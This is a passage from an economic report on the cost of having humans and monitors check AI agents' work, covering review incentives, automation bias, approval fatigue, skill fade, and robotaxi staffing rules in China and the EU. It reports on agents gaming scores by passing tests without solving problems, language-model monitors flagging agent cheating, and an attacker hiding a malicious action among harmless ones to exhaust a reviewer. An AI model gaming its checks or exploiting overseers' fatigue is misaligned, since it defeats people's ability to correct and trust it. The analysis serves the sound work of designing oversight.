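2. Every task also has a cost to verify, w·f/S, where w is the expert's wage, f is the time before the true result becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing.
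3. The firm verifies the task only if this cost is below a budget B, the most it is willing to pay for safety. In the terms of the break-even rule, B is p·d·L.
4. Together, the two comparisons sort tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

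More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but doesn't move them from right to left. Tasks move left only if experts become more experienced, results become known sooner, or B rises. Experience helps only if experts don't raise their prices faster than they improve. An expert who is twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50 percent more expensive.

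Firms can still deploy agents in the runaway risk zone. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 per task, and one task in 100 goes wrong and causes $5,000 of damage. The firm bears $1,000 of the damage, and customers and others bear the rest. A review costs $10 and catches 70 percent of errors.

| Average result per task | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | +$40 | +$37 |
| Everyone else | −$40 | −$12 |
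| Total | $0 | +$25 |

The firm earns $3 more by skipping the review, while everyone else loses $28 more. Without review, the agent creates no value and only moves $40 from other people to the firm. The paper warns about this "privately rational" deployment of unchecked systems.

Such losses may go unnoticed for a long time. Catalini and colleagues describe code that passes every functional test but contains a vulnerability that only a particular event triggers. They calculate the total amount of such output by multiplying the volume of work that agents do, the share of it that nobody verifies, and the share of that unverified work that departs from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 tasks, nobody verifies 40 percent of them, and 5 percent of those depart from the intention, 20 tasks are both faulty and unverified. Doubling the volume doubles the number to 40, even if the agents become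 no worse.

### Does checking stay expensive?

The model's pessimistic result depends on the cost to verify staying high while the cost to automate falls. The cost to verify stays high partly by definition. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, the paper counts it as execution, so only the checks that still need people count as verification. The useful question for an operator is how much those checks matter compared with the ones machines now perform.

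How much checking a cost-minimising operator buys differs by trade, because models judge posts very cheaply but people still need a long time to review code. It has also become possible to monitor agents on a large scale without many people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read entire records of agents' reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The institute tested this monitor against examples that people had identified, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

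Catalini and colleagues accept that checking by AI will become very cheap, but object that an AI checker can share blind spots with the AI it checks, as with automated code reviewers. They represent this problem with a penalty that they assume is large but do not measure. Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's automated check is more encouraging, though it used synthetic attacks, which differ from errors that the agent and the checker both fail to recognise.

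Making an automated check available can lead a cost-minimising operator to choose less thorough checking, even if the human and automated reviewers have no shared blind spots. Suppose an agent is wrong 8 percent of the time and each error costs the operator $300. A $10 human review catches 70 percent of errors, and a 62-cent automated review catches 50 percent.

| | Cost of checking | Expected loss from missed errors | Total | Actions with an undetected error |
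|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $24.00 | $24.00 | 8.0% |
| Person only | $10.00 | $7.20 | $17.20 | 2.4% |
| Automated only | $0.62 | $12.00 | $12.62 | 4.0% |
| Both | $10.62 | $3.60 | $14.22 | 1.2% |

Before the automated reviewer existed, the operator's cheapest option was to pay a person. Now the cheapest option is to use the automated reviewer alone, which lets through two-thirds more errors than the person did. A person could still catch most of the remaining errors, but there are only half as many to find, so each human review is worth half as much. Checking has become cheaper and the human share of cost has fallen to zero, but the public is less well protected. The operator would pay for both reviewers if each missed error cost it more than $357.

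### Owners who verify too much

In the example of the firm and its customers, the market provides too little checking because other people bear most of the damage. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, uses a model to show that owners can also buy too much checking.

Each firm in the model gives its AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a high score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Its objective also includes the firm's profit, so it does more useful work when that work is more profitable. The owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to reduce the score's value in the agent's objective.

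If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, and the firms want to hire more people to work alongside the agents. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise instead. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and the agents again divert some of their capacity. A single owner doesn't expect this, because one firm is too small to change wages. Owners therefore pay for a larger reduction in diversion than they get, and everyone would gain if all owners verified slightly less.

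A risk that all firms share has the opposite effect. In the model, total diversion raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each owner ignores its small contribution to that risk and so has too little reason to verify. A lower risk also encourages agents to do useful work, because the firm is more likely to keep the profit. Whether owners buy too much or too little verification depends on whether these benefits outweigh the effect on wages.

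There is little evidence on which is larger. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, which gave annual disaster probabilities of 0.1 to 1.3 percent in the central cases and up to 83 percent in one of the adverse scenarios. These are guesses by AI systems, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. The wage effect also depends on AI complementing workers. Where agents mainly replace workers, more useful AI work need not raise wages, and the argument that owners verify too much would be much weaker.

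Pinter also finds that, whichever effect is larger, people would be better off if owners spent slightly less on AI capacity than they choose to and put the money into verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the shared risk both fall. In this model, owners spend too little on verification relative to capacity, even when they would gain nothing from adding verification to their existing capacity.

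### What the employee has to gain

Operators often leave the decision to check to an employee, whose incentives differ from theirs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or use the AI's result unchecked. In their example, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent.

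With the paper's illustrative values, a worker of average efficiency who is poor at spotting errors saves 2.5 units of effort by passing on the AI's work unchecked and loses 1.4 units through more frequent failure, a net gain of 1.1. The employer gains only 0.75 units from the saved effort and loses 2.6 from the failures, a net loss of 1.85. In this model, the worker would stop checking despite being neither lazy nor overconfident.

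The amount of checking can change abruptly. A worker who is slightly better than a colleague at finding errors may check every AI result while the colleague checks none, because a check that finds too few errors isn't worth any effort. An improvement in the AI can likewise move a careful worker from checking everything to checking nothing. Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can help at one level and do harm at another, so heavier penalties for mistakes won't always produce better results for the employer.

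### Liability, insurance and competition

For the operator, L includes only the losses it expects to bear. In the example with $5,000 of damage, a $10 review saves the firm money once it bears more than $1,429, or 29 percent, of the cost of an error. Liability can raise the firm's share above that level. But if the law promises full compensation and only a quarter of victims obtain it, the firm expects to pay $1,250 per error and still skips the review.

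Victims who sue may fail because they cannot show who was responsible. Darapaneni and colleagues note that their purchasing agent's bad orders had several causes, including the vendor's page, the model that followed it, the company's decision to let the agent buy, and the monthly review cycle. Dividing the blame requires a record of what the agent read and did. Operators that expect lawsuits may prefer not to keep one, unless courts count a missing record against them.

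The effect of a fine also depends on the chance that the operator has to pay it. In another example by Darapaneni and colleagues, complying with a rule costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a punished violation would cost it 3.5 billion rupees in fines and lost reputation. Complying saves the company money if the chance of punishment for a violation is above 2.9 percent. They conclude that a regulator with too few staff will get poor compliance even with large fines.

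Liability has the least effect on the rarest and largest disasters. A company worth $10 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so its L is capped at $10 million. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster, preventing it is worth $100 per action to society and at most $10 to the company.

Insurance can solve this problem or make it worse. Suppose the firm in the example is liable for the full $5,000, but its insurer pays everything above the first $500 and charges every customer the same premium. A review then saves the firm an expected $3.50, so it stops buying $10 reviews. If the insurer instead charges less to firms that review, it can offer a discount of up to $31.50 per action, because review lowers its expected payments by that amount. The full discount would make the review worth buying. To set this discount, the insurer must know p and d. Catalini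 and colleagues expect companies that can price and insure the results of agents' work to gain a competitive advantage, and they list such insurance as one way to raise B.

Competition increases L if customers can tell which operators make fewer errors, because a careless operator then loses business. If they can't tell, a careful operator has higher costs than its rivals and no more customers. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two stable outcomes for how an industry handles data. In one, all firms handle it well because customers can compare them and would leave a careless one. In the other, all firms handle it badly because none gains by improving first. The same reasoning applies to review, since few customers would pay more for a check they couldn't observe.

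A law that requires a person to approve certain actions fixes u at zero for all competitors, whatever review costs them. If a review costs $1 and each unreviewed action causes 30 cents of harm, the law costs each operator 27 cents more per action than its own best choice would. Darapaneni and colleagues expect companies to lobby against such costs.

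## Why an hour of checking catches less over time

In the break-even rule, a reviewer's chance of catching an error, d, is fixed. Experiments suggest that d changes with what the reviewer has just seen, including the machine's answer and how often the machine has been right. An operator can therefore pay for the same hour of review every week and catch a smaller share of errors over time.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

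Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites the figures for inexperienced radiologists as evidence that checking an AI's suggestion degrades judgement.

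The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping. But wrong advice also does harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A trial of an AI system for lung pathology looks much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 observations, or 0.6 percent, and improved more often. This is compatible with the mammography results because the 0.6 percent figure covers all cases, including those in which the AI was right. An operator pays a reviewer to catch the AI's errors, so the mammography figures are closer to d.

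### Looking for something rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Detection also declines the longer people keep watch, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

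If those rates applied to an AI system's errors, a thousand results at the higher error rate would contain 500 errors, of which reviewers would miss 35. At the lower rate there would be 10 errors, and reviewers would miss 3. Fewer errors would go undetected at the lower rate, but the number reviewers catch would fall from 465 to 7, a larger drop than fewer errors alone would cause.

### Approving without reading

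Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to requests as more of them arrive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent. Each oversaw the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions that the task required and referred the other ten to the participant. People in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

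| | Decided every action | Model filtered requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), which meant they had to decide later. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. The third group's result is slightly less reliable than the others because Yan assigned some later recruits to it without randomising.

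Fatigue doesn't explain these results well, because people who saw 10 requests blocked slightly fewer than people who saw 18. Eighteen requests in about two minutes are also probably too few to tire anyone. The type of action seems to have mattered more. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35 percent let it read bank transactions. Even a reviewer who isn't tired may let through two in five unrequested actions.

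Better evidence of fatigue comes from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drugs and overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used health records to compare two explanations: clinicians are overloaded with work, or they become desensitised by seeing the same alert again. Acceptance fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert in a patient's visit, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. If each additional alert had the same effect, a clinician who accepted half of the alerts that came alone would accept about a sixth when there were four in a visit. But clinicians are often right to ignore an irrelevant alert, so the fall in acceptance overstates the fall in attention.

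Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital research, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and in some cases staff had switched alarms off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damaged files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had stopped reading approval requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information.

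### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In the experiments above, people mostly judged a suggestion or a request. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing finished work. Thirty-six participants who knew Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed a compulsory test, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect that the test missed. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functionality.

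Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. They were also confident about most of the ones they missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Almost everyone did some checking:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
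| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, an agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The number of checks is weak evidence about d if none of them could have exposed the fault.

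Time and skill were better indicators of whether participants dealt with a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

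Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The catch rate also ranged from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, which makes 39 percent a poor estimate for any particular job. It may also be too high for ordinary review, because two-thirds of the agent's results in the experiment were faulty.

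### Why attention costs more as AI improves

An employer can respond to inattention by paying for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li derive a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In their model, an AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer can't see. In the simplest case, e is also the chance that the worker catches an error, and the effort costs the worker e²/2, here in dollars. The employer pays a bonus R for every correct final result. The worker's expected gain is then

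R·(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2

More effort raises the expected bonus at a rate of Rp and the worker's cost at a rate of e, so the worker chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must set R at 0.8/p.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct result | Errors caught per 1,000 results | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | 80 | $98 |
| 1% | $80 | 8 | $9,980 |
| 0.1% | $800 | 0.8 | $999,800 |

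The effort costs the worker only 32 cents each time. The bonus has to be so large because a worker who checks nothing still collects nearly all of it. At an error rate of 1 percent, a worker who passes on the AI's answers unread earns $79.20 per result on average, and a careful worker earns $79.84. Dismissing workers for mistakes has the same weakness, since a careless worker rarely makes one.

Nobody would pay $80 to check a routine result. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might instead delay using the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

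The table shows the simplest bonus scheme. Yin and colleagues prove that any pay rule based only on whether final results are correct must eventually become unaffordable, but for cleverer rules their proof guarantees only much slower growth in pay. The model also assumes that the employer can't fine workers and that workers care only about money and effort, so conscientious people will do better than it predicts.

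Some evidence supports the model's assumption that effort falls. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment tried less hard when the AI was confident. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

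### A reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, sending them more decisions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard, which is software that scores each action's risk, allows low-scoring actions and sends the others to a person. The person's chance of judging a request correctly is

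reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one. From the 65th request onward, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
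|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the reviewer can check 25 requests before tiring and the guard escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, and the malicious action gets through 40 percent of the time. If the guard escalates 26 percent, the reviewer doesn't start to tire until there are about 100 harmless actions.

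The paper assumes the fatigue formula rather than measuring people, and its author acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Research on alerts supports the assumption that reliability falls, but the two-point steps are invented. The formula also has no term for rest. If five people shared the 125 requests, each would handle 25 and, under the formula, never tire, while the total handling time would stay about the same. The simulation is therefore an argument against overloading one reviewer. It is an argument against escalating everything only if the operator won't share out the work.

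### How thin review comes to look like waste

A fall in the catch rate can lead an operator to cut review that would have paid for itself if done carefully. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong, each error costs the operator $2,000, and a careful $10 review catches 70 percent of errors. That review saves an average of $14 per action. If the operator then halves the time per review and the catch rate drops to 20 percent, each review costs about $5 but saves only $4, so review no longer looks worthwhile.

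| | Cost of review per action | Expected loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | $10 | $6 | $16 |
| Hurried review | $5 | $16 | $21 |
| No review | $0 | $20 | $20 |

Hurried review costs more than it saves, so ending it would save $1 per action. Restoring careful review would save $5 per action, but that is hard to see from the operator's records. In 1,000 actions, the hurried reviewers find 2 of the 10 errors. A manager who still believes they catch 70 percent will conclude that the agent makes about 3 errors in 1,000 actions. At that rate, a careful $10 review would seem to prevent only $4 of loss per action.

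A low number of catches can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are poor. The manager could tell which from the missed errors, but these may surface months later or reach someone else. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved from silent approvals to some automatic ones, but its rate of reversed changes stayed flat, which suggests that reviewers may have had less to find.

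*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes another possible feedback loop, through training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly train the system to write smooth summaries, which leave later reviewers with less information to check.

### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to watch and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator no longer gets regular practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator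 training.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They point to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of practised skill among people who use AI for long periods. A study cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that programmers with a coding agent completed more at first but understood the code less, and they lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent. Twelve of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) listed losing their own understanding of the code as a concern.

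*The Institutional Window* gives a formula for how much practice a firm would have to provide. If skill fades at a rate γ, each AI failure teaches a person an amount φ, and the AI fails in a fraction π of cases, the share of cases that people must work on themselves is

h = γ/(φ·π + γ)

With illustrative values of 0.02 for γ and 1 for φ, the share is 17 percent when the AI fails in one case in ten and 67 percent when it fails in one in a hundred. The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people learn only from failures, since most people also learn something from ordinary work. But it still implies, as Bainbridge's conclusion does, that better automation can make it more expensive to keep a reviewer competent.

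Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody must authorise in time. The study of 36 people gives the objection some support. After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in those tasks to 51 percent in the next three, though their confidence barely changed.

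### Who will review later

Catalini and colleagues expect a "Missing Junior Loop" to shrink the supply of reviewers. This depends on firms hiring fewer beginners, which employment data only partly support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. They found no such fall for older workers in the same jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero.

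The studies measure different things. Danish workers who already have jobs could keep their hours while American firms hire fewer beginners. Higher interest rates, or a pullback after firms hired heavily for programming jobs in the pandemic, could also explain part of the American result. If the decline in hiring is real and lasts, reviewers' wages would rise only years later, when the missing beginners would have become experts. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because a trainee can leave for a competitor that paid for none of the training.

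### What could keep reviewers attentive

Operators can send people fewer and better-chosen decisions. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. In Yan's experiment, the model's filter raised the share of requests that deserved refusal from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10, but people still blocked no more of them. Filtering saved about 15 percent of their time, so it may be worth having for that alone. Of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey, 11 preferred check-ins at milestones, but their preference doesn't show that they catch more that way.

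Giving reviewers more AI help may not make up for the decline. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They had to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own reading.

An employer can keep reviewers attentive and measure how well they check by planting known mistakes in a small share of the work and paying a bonus for each one caught. In the model by Yin and colleagues, planting errors in 5 percent of results with a $16 bonus produces an effort of 0.8 and costs an average of 64 cents per result, however rarely the AI fails. The catch rate on planted errors also estimates d, so a manager can tell whether a low error count reflects a good agent or a poor reviewer. In simulations with survey and protein data, the method cut the budget needed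 for a given precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent, but the simulated workers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes. People in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were briefly more attentive after a visible failure, which suggests that real reviewers would respond too. If that attention fades after one correct result, though, the employer would have to plant errors often.

Paying workers for each real error they find could also work. With the same values and an AI that errs once in 100 results, an $80 bonus for each genuine correction also produces an effort of 0.8. The employer pays the bonus for only 8 results in 1,000, so the average per result is again 64 cents. This avoids the paradox because a worker who passes on the AI's answers unread earns nothing. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, however, the bonus would have to be $800 and a worker would earn one about every 1,250 results,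 so pay would depend heavily on luck. Somebody also has to confirm that each reported error is real, or workers will gain by inventing errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks and regular practice without AI, but did not test these measures. The fatigue simulation supports rotation only because its formula makes a fresh reviewer perfect. Rotation can also take extra time, depending on the work. A moderator can take over a queue of posts partway through without losing anything, but a developer who takes over the review of a long agent run first has to read what the last reviewer already knew.

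## Rules and liability that require human staff

An operator that would save money by cutting human oversight will keep it only if something makes cutting it more expensive. Three kinds of rule can do this, each by changing a different part of the cost formula, c = K/(H·a) + e + r·t·w, or of the break-even rule for a single review, p·d·L > t·w.

| Kind of rule | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
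| Fixed number of staff | Sets a minimum human cost per machine, however little help the machines need | China's guideline of one remote safety officer per three driverless taxis |
| Duty to have capable oversight | Tends to raise the wage w and the handling time t, but leaves the number of staff to the operator | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| Responsibility for outcomes | Raises L, the operator's own loss from an error | Shenzhen's rule that the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for crashes it causes |

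If a rule requires one person for every n machines, the human cost per action is w/(n·a), where w is the hourly wage and a is the number of actions each machine takes per hour. This cost does not depend on the review rate or the handling time, so an operator whose software needs half as much help still pays the same wages.

### Three cars per person in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis run with no staff on board if the city government approves, the cars stay in a designated area, and the operator has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

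These officers do more than Waymo's remote assistants, because they must be able to take control of a car. In its January 2025 drafting notes for an industry standard, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences calls for the officer to watch each car and its surroundings throughout normal running, and to take control or pull the car over when something goes wrong. One person could plausibly do that for three cars but not for 40, so the ratio determined how officers work as well as how many cars each one covers.

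WeRide reported 10 vehicles per person for 2024, the guideline's first full year, and 40 a year later. No national rule expressly permits either figure, but the guideline has large gaps:

- It allows remote officers only for Level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere. 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026), in a Chinese blue book on automated driving, class today's robotaxis as Level 4, meaning that they drive themselves only within set areas and conditions. The guideline requires a safety officer on board every Level 4 taxi, so read literally it would rule out the driverless services that Chinese companies already run.
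- It covers only vehicles with national product approval. Chinese robotaxis have mostly operated as pilots, under testing and demonstration permits from cities.
- It is a trial guideline, which ranks below laws, regulations and formal ministry rules.

City permits are the most likely legal basis for having one person oversee 40 vehicles. The guideline can't be the basis, because it lets local authorities tighten its requirements but not loosen them. 赵 and colleagues also list uneven enforcement across regions as one of the industry's problems.

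### What each ratio costs

These figures assume that a remote officer costs 40 yuan an hour and that the operator staffs every post around the clock. 赵 and colleagues cite a securities firm's estimate that a robotaxi costs about 340 yuan a day to run. If that includes one remote officer on duty for every 40 vehicles, remote staff cost 24 yuan per vehicle per day and everything else costs 316 yuan. The last column uses Pony.ai's revenue of 14.70 yuan per order.

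| Vehicles per person | Remote staff per car per day | Total per car per day | Oversight share of average cost | Orders a day to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 yuan | 340 yuan | 7% | 23 |
| 10 | 96 yuan | 412 yuan | 23% | 28 |
| 3 | 320 yuan | 636 yuan | 50% | 43 |
| 1 | 960 yuan | 1,276 yuan | 75% | 87 |

At three vehicles per person, remote staff cost 116,800 yuan per car per year. Two years of that would exceed the price of Pony.ai's 2027 model, which is under 230,000 yuan according to the blue book. At one vehicle per person, a remote officer costs as much as a driver on the same wage, so automation saves nothing on driving wages.

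A binding 3-to-1 rule would thus make robotaxis fit the claim that human oversight comes to dominate cost, although the cause would be the law rather than the cars' need for help. The effect would be even larger in America, where Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At $30 an hour, staffing would cost $1.26 a mile instead of 9 cents. That $1.26 is a third of the cost of keeping a driver in every car around the clock.

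### After the Wuhan stoppage

After Baidu's cars stopped across Wuhan in March 2026, regulators first suspended new licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In mid-April, three central ministries ordered the whole industry to review and correct its safety oversight, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). Fleets kept growing, presumably with cars approved before the halt. Pony.ai added about 250 cars in two months and raised its year-end target from 3,000 to 3,500.

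Shenzhen loosened its staffing rules during the pause. Its 2022 regulation had required a safety officer inside Level 4 cars, as Yicai Global's *Shenzhen Lays Out China’s First Rules for Self-Driving Cars* reported at the time. The city passed what Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls the first major revision on May 25, and it took effect on July 1. The revised regulation lets Level 4 cars run without a driver on roads that the traffic police designate, and it contains no supervision ratio. Instead, it sets these duties:

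- A car that develops a fault must reduce the risk by itself, for example by switching on its hazard lights and parking where it doesn't obstruct traffic, or by slowing down and using remote assistance.
- The owner or manager answers for traffic violations while the car drives itself, and pays compensation for crashes for which the car is responsible. If a defect caused the crash, the owner can reclaim the money from the manufacturer or seller.
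- Manufacturers and sellers must provide prompt technical support or rescue in serious breakdowns. A company that has no such service and ignores an order to create one faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

The liability provisions apply to registered vehicles, while test and demonstration cars come under separate rules. A 2025 consultation draft of those rules required a safety officer for each driverless car but did not make clear whether one officer could serve several cars.

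*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises Shanghai measures that took effect on October 30, 2026. Its author compiled the online guide with the help of language models and describes it as not authoritative. Under the measures, a test or demonstration car with nobody on board needs its own remote officer by default, though an operator can apply to have each officer cover up to three vehicles. The operator must also send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, set a ratio of three vehicles per person in September and requires each officer to complete 40 hours of training and 50 hours of remote operation.

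One city with strict staffing rules can greatly lower a company's average number of vehicles per person. If a tenth of a 1,000-car fleet ran at three vehicles per person and the rest at 40, the company would need 56 people on duty, or about 18 vehicles per person overall.

National rules are moving toward responsibility for outcomes. A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems takes effect on July 1, 2027, and TechNode reports that it covers remote assistance. These systems must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and inspectors will test this before approval.

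A draft revision of the national traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations, unless it can prove that the automated driving function was not involved. Shenzhen holds the owner or manager responsible. The difference affects staffing because a penalty encourages an operator to hire remote staff only if the operator ends up paying it. If a carmaker paid for a violation that an understaffed taxi company could have prevented, the carmaker would have to recover the money from the taxi company by contract.

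### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires capable human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. Robotaxis, content moderation and ordinary coding agents mostly fall outside it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

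The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work.

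Neither article requires a person to check every result, so an employer could comply while checking far fewer. Good evidence of compliance would include training records, a written power to overrule the software, and logs of its use. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces on camera. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

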